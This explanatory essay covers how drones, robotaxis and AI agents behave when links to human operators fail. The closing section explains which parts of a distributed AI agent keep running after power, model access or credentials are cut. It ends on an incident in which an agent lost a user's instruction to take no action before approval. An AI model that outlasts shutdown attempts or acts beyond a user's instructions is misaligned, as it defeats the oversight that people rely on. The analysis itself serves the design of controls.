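Most military aircraft have to keep moving, so designers usually combine several behaviours. The aircraft might first circle for a few minutes in case the link comes back, which only uses up fuel. Then it might climb, because high ground and the curve of the Earth block most of the radio signals that drones use. The maximum line-of-sight distance between two antennas, in kilometres, is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of their heights in metres. A drone at 100 metres can reach a 10-metre mast about 54 km away, and at 900 metres it can reach the same mast from about 136 km. However, climbing also brings the drone into view of enemy radar.

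If climbing does not restore the link, the aircraft can fly home along a stored route. Air traffic controllers like this because they can clear the route in advance, and gunners on the drone's own side like it because it helps them recognise the drone. But an enemy who has watched one drone fly home can wait beside the route for the next. The enemy can also jam a drone to make it fly home, then follow it to the people who launched it.

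The crew could store four routes and pick one before each flight. An enemy would then have to watch all four, but unless the crew reported its choice each time, the controllers would have to keep all four clear. If the aircraft cannot get home, it can land or crash at a place the crew chose beforehand, ideally one where nobody will get hurt or recover the equipment.

A drone is hardest to stop by jamming if it continues its mission when it loses its radio link. The risks are modest for a camera drone, but an armed drone may attack something after its operator can no longer call it off.

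### Three aircraft that went astray

On 13 September 2009, the crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, lost control of it during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The US Air Force said the drone was on course to leave Afghan airspace, so a crewed aircraft brought it down over a remote area in the north. Later accounts add that a missile from an F-15E fighter knocked out the drone's engine, the link then came back, and the Reaper's crew flew it into a mountain. The fighter could override the drone without a radio link, but only by destroying it.

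On 2 August 2010 a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. Its software should have returned it to its airfield when this happened. The New York Times reported that month that the helicopter instead flew about 37 km on its own and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, and that the Navy blamed a software fault. Operators switched to another ground station, regained control and brought it back.

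In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American reconnaissance drone. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's link to make it fly by autopilot, then sent it false satellite-navigation signals. He said it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. American officials said the operators had lost control because of a malfunction, and denied that Iran had taken the drone over.

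The engineer's method is possible in principle. Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin misled a small civilian helicopter drone with false signals. But military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to forge, and a military drone usually has other instruments that track its movement. The nearly intact airframe is weak evidence for either account, since a drone that glided down after a fault might also survive. Neither government has published evidence that would show which account is correct.

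If Iran's account is true, the drone's return behaviour helped the enemy. A machine that flies home on its own needs data on where home is, and somebody who can corrupt that data can choose where it lands.

### Jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine both armies attack with small drones that a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. A jammer near the target has a large advantage over the pilot, because a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 1 km from it, the jammer's signal is 100 times as strong at the drone, and at half a kilometre it is 400 times as strong. The drone is also flying low by then, so hills and trees weaken the pilot's signal. The link therefore tends to fail when the pilot needs it most, in the last few hundred metres before the target.

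Some drones replace the radio link with an optical fibre, a strand of glass less than a millimetre thick that unwinds from a spool on the drone as it flies. The fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Jammers have no effect on light inside the fibre, and the drone gives off no radio signal that could reveal it or its pilot.

Russia began using fibre-optic drones on a large scale in 2024. In early 2025 the drones helped Russia cut the main supply road to the Ukrainian troops who had seized a small part of its Kursk region, and in March Ukraine lost most of the ground it held there. By the end of 2025 both armies were flying fibre-optic drones 20 km or more.

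The fibre lets the pilot override the drone until impact, but a 10-kilometre spool can weigh a kilogram or more, which reduces the weight of explosives the drone can carry. The fibre can also snag on a tree or snap, leaving the drone with no link, much as a harbour mine stopped working when an enemy dragged a hook through its cable. The enemy can also follow a strand lying across a field back towards the pilot.

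The other answer is to have software on the drone do the last part of the pilot's job. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. The software stores the target's appearance, finds it in each new picture and steers the drone to keep the target in the centre. From then on, the drone can continue without the link. At 100 km an hour, it covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds.

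Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in March 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. On average, an army needs nearly seven drones per hit at 15 percent and fewer than one and a half at 75 percent. These are wartime estimates, and makers and users have reasons to report good results, but even half of that improvement would explain the demand. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits.

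On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones that it had hidden in lorries near the airfields. Its pilots controlled them over Russian mobile phone networks. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to finish the mission, following a planned route and attacking targets the agency had designated.

American weapons have similar abilities. The Switchblade 600, a small aircraft with a warhead, can circle for about 40 minutes before it attacks. Earlier versions that lost the data link could keep pursuing a target the operator had already selected, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

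Being unable to call off an attack matters more the longer the weapon flies alone. A bus travelling at 50 km an hour covers 250 metres in 18 seconds and 33 km in 40 minutes, by which time the street that the operator checked may have filled with people.

The tracking software can also lose its target. If a tank drives behind a barn and a vehicle comes out the other side, the software has to determine whether it is the same tank. If the software accepts anything that looks like a tank, the drone has in effect chosen a new target, although its makers would say it was only following the old one.

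### Directive 3000.09

The American rules on this are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2012 version had a specific rule for a lost link, but the 2023 version that replaced it does not.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft with a poor or lost link | Must not choose and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected | No specific rule |
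| Limits on each attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Weapon that cannot keep within those limits | Ends the attack or asks an operator | The same |
| Supervised weapons that defend a base | People at the same place | People may be elsewhere on a network |

The missing rule may matter less than it first appears. Both versions define a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. Under the 2023 text, such a weapon is exempt from a special review by senior officials only if it has no mode in which it is meant to choose targets itself. A drone that picked its own targets when jammed would have such a mode, so its makers would need those officials' approval to develop it and again before the armed forces received it. The 2012 rule was not absolute either, because the same kind of approval could allow a weapon that did not comply with it.

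This supports the official account, reported in Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core of the policy did not change. But an engineer reading the later text has to work out from definitions what an armed drone must do without a link, which the 2012 text stated directly. Paul Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, went through the new text paragraph by paragraph and did not mention the deletion. He had led the group that drafted the original, so he either thought the change unimportant or missed it.

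An operator can select a "specific target group" as well as a single target. Under the 2023 text, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. So a drone that loses contact after its operator has selected a column of tanks may choose any tank in that column, but may not search for tanks of the same type elsewhere.

A drone that cannot finish an attack within the limits on time and area must end the attack or contact an operator. Without a link, it has to end the attack. But a drone with ten minutes left, inside its area and tracking a selected target, may continue without contacting an operator.

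Scharre pointed out a change that makes the link more important. Under the old text, a weapon that automatically defended a base had to be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now the people can be elsewhere, and the military can also put such weapons on uncrewed boats and vehicles to defend them, without the senior review.

The directive requires that an operator of a supervised weapon be able to end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails. Its definition of failure includes jamming and poor communications. Read literally, this means the operator must be able to stop the weapon when the link is down, which no radio can guarantee. A designer could meet the requirement by making the weapon cease fire whenever it loses contact, but the directive does not say this explicitly. Anyone with a jammer could then stop a boat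 from defending itself with such a weapon.

The directive does not cover mines, unarmed craft or munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. A fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers all the way to its target seems to count as a hand-guided munition.

The rules may have changed again. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No new version seems to have become public by early December, but one may exist. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in April the Pentagon approved new guidance on how it picks targets but did not announce it.

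The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its link. If the Pentagon wants such drones to choose targets, it will have to explain how they fit that definition. The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The boats off California show how hard that is to achieve when the Navy's AI relies on a link owned by SpaceX.

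A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the dangers of rewriting the directive quickly. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or weakened commanders' ability to use their own judgement. He wrote that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

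The deputy defence secretary can already waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a provision that would require the Pentagon to report such waivers. A Senate panel has approved its own rules for autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

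### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the same conventional weapons treaty that contains the rules for expiring landmines. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts until 2026 to draft elements of an agreement, which might or might not be legally binding. A conference of the treaty's members was to consider the result in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none was in force that year.

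The group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Many governments want a treaty, but the United States and Russia have resisted one. In September 2025, 42 countries told the group that they wanted "meaningful human control" over such weapons, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Australia was not among them. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both phrases leave more room for interpretation than "meaningful human control".

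None of these phrases specifies what should happen when the link fails. One government could argue that a commander who has limited a weapon's targets, area and flying time controls it for the whole flight. Another could reply that control means being able to stop the weapon, which the commander cannot do once the link is lost. If a treaty required "meaningful human control" without specifying which reading applies, both governments could sign it and then build very different weapons.

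The group did make some progress on this point. Its 2023 report, adopted by consensus, listed ways in which countries should keep control, including limits on the types of target a weapon can attack and on how long and over what area it operates. A weapon can apply these limits without a radio link. But the report contains no figures, whereas governments in 1907 agreed on a one-hour limit for drifting mines.

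### Whether a weapon without a link may choose new targets

Many people who want strict rules would accept a drone that loses its link and finishes an attack on a tank its operator picked, but a drone that loses its link while it is still searching is a harder case.

People who would let a drone keep searching for targets after it loses its radio link argue that a ban rewards the side that jams best. Suppose an army sends 100 drones to look for missile launchers far behind the front, and the enemy can jam 80 of them. If jammed drones may not choose targets, only 20 are still useful, and a better jammer could reduce that to five. An enemy whose own drones follow no such rule would lose far fewer of them to jamming. Fibre-optic cables are too short for the distance, and target tracking helps only after someone has found a target.

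The Pentagon's new targeting guidance says that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. Describing current practice, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials often cite an American rule requiring a human in the loop, but that no such rule exists.

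The worst time to rely on a drone's own decisions may be when it loses its radio link. Jamming often means that a nearby enemy has prepared for the drone, and that enemy may also have brought decoys. The drone's information about friendly forces also goes out of date. After half an hour, a friendly unit driving at 20 km an hour can be 10 km from its last reported position.

Mistakes also multiply when many drones run the same software. Suppose the software mistakes one in 200 civilian lorries for a missile launcher, and each of the 80 jammed drones examines 50 lorries without finding a real launcher. About 18 of the drones would attack a lorry. If their links worked, the drones would instead ask an operator for permission to attack. They would report about 20 false sightings, and an operator who caught 90% of these mistakes would approve about two attacks.

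Both arguments seem right to me as far as they go, and which matters more depends on the target.

A warship in a war zone or a working air-defence radar is hard to confuse with anything civilian. Israel's Harpy, a drone that armies have used for decades, searches an area for radar transmissions and dives on the source without an operator's approval. A radar crew can avoid the attack by switching the radar off, which gives people nearby some protection. Lorries and people on foot are harder to identify as military targets, so the case for requiring a radio link to attack them, or for not attacking, is much stronger.

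Limits on time and area would reduce the harm from a mistake by a drone or boat that has lost its radio link. A drone that may search a marked area for only 20 minutes works under a lease, which a jammer cannot extend. The time limit is more dependable than the area limit because an onboard clock keeps running whatever the enemy transmits, while a drone that finds its position by satellite may not detect that it has left the area if the enemy interferes with the signal.

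## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in traffic: San Francisco 2025 and Wuhan 2026

The Navy's test boats drifted in open water when they lost their satellite link, but a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, may be in the middle of a junction or on an elevated ring road when it stops to wait for instructions. Cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, did this across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. Three months later, about a hundred cars run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan.

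### What a remote assistant does

A robotaxi's own computer steers, brakes and accelerates. When its software cannot confidently interpret a situation, such as a police officer waving traffic around a fallen tree, it sends pictures to a remote assistant, a person in an office who might reply that the left lane is clear. AVSC (2023), an industry group that publishes recommended practices for driverless cars, describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations, without direct control of the vehicle. The software may reject advice it calculates to be unsafe.

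In remote driving, a person far away steers and brakes while watching video from the car. This needs a much better link than remote assistance does. If the picture and the command together take half a second to travel, a car at 50 km an hour covers 7 metres in that time. A remote assistant's answer can take several seconds without harm, as long as the car is waiting somewhere safe. An ISO standard for low-speed driverless vehicles covers remote driving only under very limited conditions. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, a law in force in the Chinese city of Chongqing since November 2026 allows a remote safety officer to take over a car through a cloud platform.

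### Where the car comes to rest

A driverless car that abandons its trip must come to rest in a minimal risk condition, but the usual definition does not say how safe the stopping place has to be. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says he has argued for four years that the definition should set a minimum level of safety. Engineers call a car level 4 if it can handle its own emergencies within its operating area, and level 3 if a person must be ready to take over. Smith writes that a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic until a remote assistant replies, when a human driver would not pause there.

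A designer might sensibly have a car wait in its lane for a remote assistant's reply. If the assistant normally replies within ten seconds, pulling over for every question would hold up traffic more than waiting. But if the reply takes 20 minutes, the car has in effect broken down in the road, and its software may still be treating the delay as a brief pause. A watchdog timer could prevent this by making the car look for somewhere to park if no reply arrived within, for example, 30 seconds.

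### Cruise, 2022 and 2023

Robotaxis from Cruise, a General Motors company, had already blocked streets in San Francisco after losing their connection. Wired reported that nearly 60 stopped over about 90 minutes on the night of 28 June 2022, after losing contact with a company server. In August 2023, about ten stopped in the North Beach district. Cruise said that phones at a music festival on the other side of the city had overloaded the mobile network. The day before, state regulators had voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides at any hour. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

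The server failure cut Cruise's control channel, and the festival overloaded it. In 2025 Waymo's channel was overloaded because the people answering requests from the cars could not keep up.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut electricity to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. California drivers must treat a dead signal as an all-way stop. Waymo programs its cars to do the same, but a car sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it may go. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the day, says that the blackout caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

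San Francisco held a hearing on 2 March 2026. The SFCTA, the city's transport planning agency, published a summary. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported other details.

| Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| More than 7,000 dark signals crossed | Waymo |
| More than 1,500 cars stalled | City |
| At least 63 cars retrieved by hand | City (Waymo counts 62) |
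| Ambulance delayed by 40 minutes | City |
| 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, with up to 53 minutes on hold | City |

According to KQED, "stalled" here means that a car could not move for two minutes or more. The city's count of 1,500 stalls may include some cars more than once, because *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) puts Waymo's fleet in the city at only 800 to 1,000. The city's count and Waymo's figure of 7,000 successful crossings can both be right, which would mean about one long stop for every five signals crossed. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, so the public cannot tell whether a typical stop lasted three minutes or an hour.

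At least three of the cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed the ambulance, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo said its own roadside staff or tow trucks handled the retrievals it counted, but that first responders had to move a car by hand in two cases.

The hotline was supposed to give police and firefighters a separate way to reach the company. But Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The hotline was therefore slow when the city most needed cars moved. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the streets, KTVU reports. Waymo paused its service, directed the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

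A lost phone signal might also have stopped some cars, since phone masts need electricity. Smith raised this possibility soon after the blackout but said he had not asked Waymo whether it had backup connections. Neither Waymo's account nor the SFCTA's summary mentions mobile coverage. Many of the cars must have had a working connection, because their requests reached Waymo and the company could direct them to park, but parts of the blacked-out districts may still have had no signal.

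### How the queue grows

Suppose a company has 40 assistants and each request takes one of them 30 seconds. Together they can clear 80 requests a minute. On an ordinary evening, 50 arrive each minute, and hardly any car has to wait. A blackout raises the number to 120. The queue grows by 40 every minute, so after half an hour 1,200 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

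When the power returns, requests fall to 50 a minute and the staff can reduce the backlog by 30 a minute. Clearing it takes another 40 minutes, even though the signals are working again.

To keep up with 120 requests a minute, the company would need sixty assistants, and on most evenings it would be paying twenty of them to sit idle. It could instead change the software so that the cars sent a third fewer requests, or 80 a minute. It could also answer the most urgent requests first. If four of the 120 came from cars blocking an ambulance or a fire engine, assistants could answer those four within a minute or so, and the rest would wait only a little longer.

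The example assumes that waiting cars do not generate new requests, but a car that stops in a lane may block the car behind it, which then requests help too. In pictures from San Francisco, Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others. An assistant who takes requests strictly in order could spend 30 seconds on a car that cannot move until somebody frees the one in front, whose request is further down the queue. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting requests, which he has seen elsewhere in the industry, can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

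According to KQED, Waymo said it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43, although the SFCTA says the company declined to disclose this ratio at the hearing. Waymo has not published how long a request takes. If each took 30 seconds, all 70 operators working at once could handle 140 a minute. If 900 cars in a city without power each sent one request every five minutes, the operators would receive 180 a minute, not counting requests from other cities.

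Some of the operators work in the Philippines, and city supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on people so far away in an emergency. Waymo replied that the operators' location had made no difference in the blackout. That seems plausible, since a backlog would have built up just as fast with the same number of operators in San Francisco.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped, The Standard reported, while other press counts range from 80 to 200. The cars stopped in live lanes on main roads, including elevated ring roads, and other vehicles rear-ended some of them. The police said nobody was hurt.

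Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out in fast traffic. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* describes a man stuck in a stopped car on an elevated road with lorries passing on both sides. He could not get through with the SOS button, and calls from the rear screen kept cutting off. After almost two hours, the car drove itself to the edge of the road. He still had nowhere to walk to, so he called the police, and about an hour later officers and a driver from the company got him out.

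Some people reached the company more easily than others. A passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) waited ten minutes after a message on the screen said help would come in five, then pressed the SOS button and reached customer service within seconds. The agent offered a refund and said the passenger could leave. iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes someone who called the company more than 20 times before anyone answered.

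The SOS button in these cars makes a phone call, so its usefulness depends on the person who answers. An emergency stop on a factory machine cuts the power without needing anyone to respond. When a hundred cars stop at once, a hundred or more passengers press the SOS button within a few minutes.

### Why the Baidu cars stopped

The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary cause, and customer service agents blamed the network. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published in July, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered the "minimum risk" response that stopped them where they were.

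Earlier reports gave a different explanation. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, which cites Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports that a preliminary inquiry had ruled out outside interference and found that Baidu engineers had ordered the cars to stop so that they could collect data. Carscoops (2026) gives the same explanation but credits it to an unnamed source.

The cars may have stopped because their connection failed, in which case the lost-link behaviour was badly chosen, or because engineers ordered them to, in which case the channel worked and the cars followed their rightful operator's command. Passengers' experiences do not show which happened. The man's car could have driven to the edge of the road because its connection came back or because somebody sent a new command. The SOS call that went through shows that at least one car had a phone signal, but the driving software may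 use a separate connection.

Neither Baidu nor the authorities seem to have published a cause by early December. On 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish its findings, and NOWnews said the final report was due by the end of May. In September FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not explained the failure or said what it had changed since.

Baidu suspended its robotaxis throughout Wuhan on 1 April. The suspension lasted four months, far longer than the stoppage itself. At the beginning of August people could order robotaxis again in three outlying districts, though FintecDaily found users in one of them, Caidian, who waited a long time without getting a car.

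### Waymo's changes and California's rules

Waymo has updated the software across its whole fleet to tell cars when they are in an area with a power cut, so they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests to remote staff. It also says it has improved its staffing for large incidents, trained its hotline staff further and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. At the hearing, it would not say how many people it had added.

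Reducing the number of requests the cars send is probably the most effective of these changes, because it lowers demand when demand is highest. But it also means that nobody checks some decisions that a person used to check, and it covers only power cuts. After an earthquake, cars with good information about power cuts could still send thousands of requests about rubble in the road, even if the signals were working.

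California already required a driverless car to be able to reach a minimal risk condition. Its operator had to have a communication link to the car and a plan telling police and firefighters how to remove it from the road. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, added duties from 1 July 2026. Companies must staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds, KQED reports. Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic boundary around an emergency, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. Police can issue the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to fine.

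These rules would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold, but Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told the hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car even after firefighters get through to them. Cars receive the electronic boundary through the company's link, so it has no effect on a car that has lost its connection.

San Francisco itself has little power to go further, because state agencies regulate robotaxis in California.

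### China's mandatory standard

Two weeks after the Wuhan stoppage, China's industry ministry told local governments to inspect their road-test programmes and fix any problems, according to Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026). Later in April, Bloomberg reported that Beijing had stopped issuing new robotaxi permits. Gioino writes that the halt prevented companies from expanding their fleets, starting new tests or moving into more cities. Existing services elsewhere could continue.

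China was also turning a voluntary standard from 2024 into a compulsory one. It issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems, on 30 July 2026, and the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027. TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final text. Press reports describe these requirements for level 4 cars:

- The system must manage risks by itself, without relying on remote assistance for the driving task, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), which described the June draft.
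- If communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the system on board must carry out a reasonable control strategy on its own and may not leave the problem to the assistant. This is iFeng's paraphrase of the June draft.
- When the car has to give up its trip, it should move to a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic and stop there. Sun Hang, one of the people who drafted the standard, explained this aim to the news agency Xinhua, as 唐 (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, reports.

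The standard also requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. Such a driver would not stop in the middle lane of a ring road because of a lost phone signal, so this rule supports the same conclusion as the other three.

If Baidu's cars stopped because they lost their connection, the new standard addresses the problem directly. But it leaves some room for judgement, because "reasonable" sets no limit on how far a car may drive without a link or how long it may take to get off the road. Models already approved need not comply until 1 August 2028, under the transition period in the June draft. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* notes that a Baidu company helped draft the text. That is normal for a technical standard, and Baidu presumably knows more about the Wuhan failure than any other drafter.

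If the engineers' command stopped the cars, the provisions on lost communication would not have helped, and Baidu would have needed safeguards against its own commands. It could have tried the command on one parked car first, which might also have prevented some of the cloud companies' outages. It could also have given its engineers two stop commands. The ordinary one would tell a car to leave the traffic and park, much as a category 1 stop brakes a machine before cutting its power. Engineers would still need an immediate stop for a car whose steering had malfunctioned, but sending that command to a hundred cars at once should require a second person's approval.

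### When stopping is not safe

An industry source quoted in FintecDaily said that the Wuhan cars had probably run a safety check and stopped to protect their passengers. The source also said that California required robotaxis to stop in place in such cases, but California requires a car to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, which is not the same as stopping in place.

On a fast road, a stopped car is dangerous mainly to the people behind it. A driver travelling at 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 75 metres to stop. If a bend or a lorry hides the robotaxi until it is 50 metres away, the driver will hit it unless there is room to swerve. The danger grows with the size of the fleet, because a hundred cars stopped in one evening create this hazard in a hundred places.

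A robotaxi that loses its link should therefore be fail-operational for its last few minutes on the road, able to keep driving until it reaches a safe place to stop. Suppose a car on an elevated road loses its link 3 km before the next exit. At 60 km an hour, it needs three minutes to get there using its onboard cameras and maps. Nobody at the company can stop it during that time, but that seems a much smaller risk than standing in a live lane for two hours. The company could also set different limits for different activities, so that a car without a link might have to refuse new passengers at once but have ten minutes to find a parking place. Letting cars keep driving also makes jamming less attractive, since an attacker who jams the signal on a bridge would not leave the bridge full of stopped cars.

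Moving is not always safer, however. In October 2023 another car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the right way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here the software had not recognised what had happened. A car that has just hit something should stay where it is until a person has looked under it.

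The rule therefore has to depend on why the car is stopping. If a car has only lost its connection, its sensors and steering still work, so it should move out of traffic. If its cameras or brakes have failed, even a short drive may be too dangerous, and it may have to stop in the lane with its hazard lights on.

### Who may move a car that nobody can reach

Anyone can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, and in 2023 activists in San Francisco did it by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet. Moving a stopped one is harder. The passenger may be drunk or have no driving licence. A passing motorist has no authority over the car and cannot tell whether it will start driving again by itself.

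That leaves the company's own crews and the emergency services to move the stopped cars. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. San Francisco officials told the hearing that removing the cars was not the city's job, and Waymo's representatives acknowledged this. Smith writes that cities whose first responders spend time on this work are in effect subsidising the robotaxi companies.

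Under Shanghai rules in force since 30 October 2026, companies must send staff to an immobilised driverless test car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. The rules also normally require one remote safety officer for each car, or one for every three with special approval. These ratios are not directly comparable with Waymo's because a safety officer has a broader job than a Waymo assistant, but they would leave far more people available in a crisis.

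The 15-minute rule suits a single breakdown. If a hundred cars stopped at once, the company would need close to a hundred people on call to comply, and they would have to drive through the traffic jam the cars had caused. In San Francisco, ten crews taking 45 minutes per car would have needed more than five hours to retrieve 63 cars.

Firefighters can't wait that long when a car is blocking their way to a burning building. They need a way to move it that works without a phone call, such as a coded card that releases the brakes and switches the car to manual driving. A thief could steal such a card, and a car that cannot reach its company cannot check whether the card has been cancelled. But the thief would have to be next to the car and could take only one at a time, whereas someone who broke into the company's network might be able to command the whole fleet. The card is less useful for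 robotaxis without a steering wheel, such as those of the American company Zoox, which firefighters would have to push or tow.

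## Stopping AI agents that run on many computers

An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own, may run on several computers belonging to different companies, so unplugging one of them may stop only part of it. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine is easier to deal with by hand, because it is in one place and somebody can push it.

### The parts of an agent

OpenClaw is an open-source agent released in November 2025. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, explains that it runs on the user's own computer and is most useful with complete access to the user's digital life, including email, calendar and chat apps. The owner can give it orders through an ordinary messaging app such as WhatsApp. Suppose somebody asks an agent like this to tidy an inbox:

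1. The program on the owner's computer sends the request to a language model, usually on a server in another company's data centre.
2. The model returns text, which can include a command, such as a search for old emails.
3. The program runs the command. To open the mailbox it uses a credential from the owner, such as a password or an access token, a long code that the mail service accepts instead of a password.
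4. The program adds the result to the conversation and sends it back to the model, which replies with the next command.

This loop repeats until the model replies that the job is finished. The model cannot access the inbox directly, and the program depends on the model for each next command. The program may also start jobs by itself on a schedule, and it can start sub-agents, which are further loops that work on parts of a task. By default, OpenClaw allows four main runs and eight sub-agents at the same time, according to the *Command queue* page of its manual.

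### What each cut leaves running

| What somebody cuts | What stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Power to the owner's computer | The program and everything it runs there | Work already handed to other computers, such as an email scheduled for tomorrow |
| Access to the model | New commands | Commands already running |
| Credentials | Use of those accounts | Work on local files and in other accounts |
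| Network | Contact with remote models and accounts | Anything running on the computer itself, including a model stored there |

Cutting off an agent's access to its model may not stop the agent's actions. If the model has already written and run a short script that deletes old emails until none are left, the script can finish without the model. Users can also give OpenClaw a list of backup models to try when the first is unavailable. This keeps the agent working during an outage, but it also means the agent may keep running after a company cuts off its own model.

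Cancelling an agent's credentials is probably the best first step in most cases, because an agent can do the most harm through its accounts. The owner can do it from any device, and it affects every copy of the agent that uses the same credential. If a company has agents on 200 laptops, an administrator can cancel their access to the mail system in one place instead of asking 200 people to stop them. But some services continue to accept a token until it expires, which might take an hour. And if the agent logs in as its owner, cancelling the login locks the owner out too, so an agent should have its own account.

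Switching off a computer stops an agent only until somebody switches the computer on again. In Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, scheduled tasks run only while the computer is awake and the app is open. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Cowork skips a task that comes due while the computer is asleep, then runs it when the computer wakes. This is convenient for a weekly report, but somebody who shut a laptop overnight to prevent a faulty task would start the task by opening the laptop in the morning. Applying ISO's rule for factory machines, that a reset must not restart the machine, would help.

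### An inbox in February 2026

Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program shortens the earlier conversation to fit the amount of text the model can handle. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that her instruction was lost during compaction.

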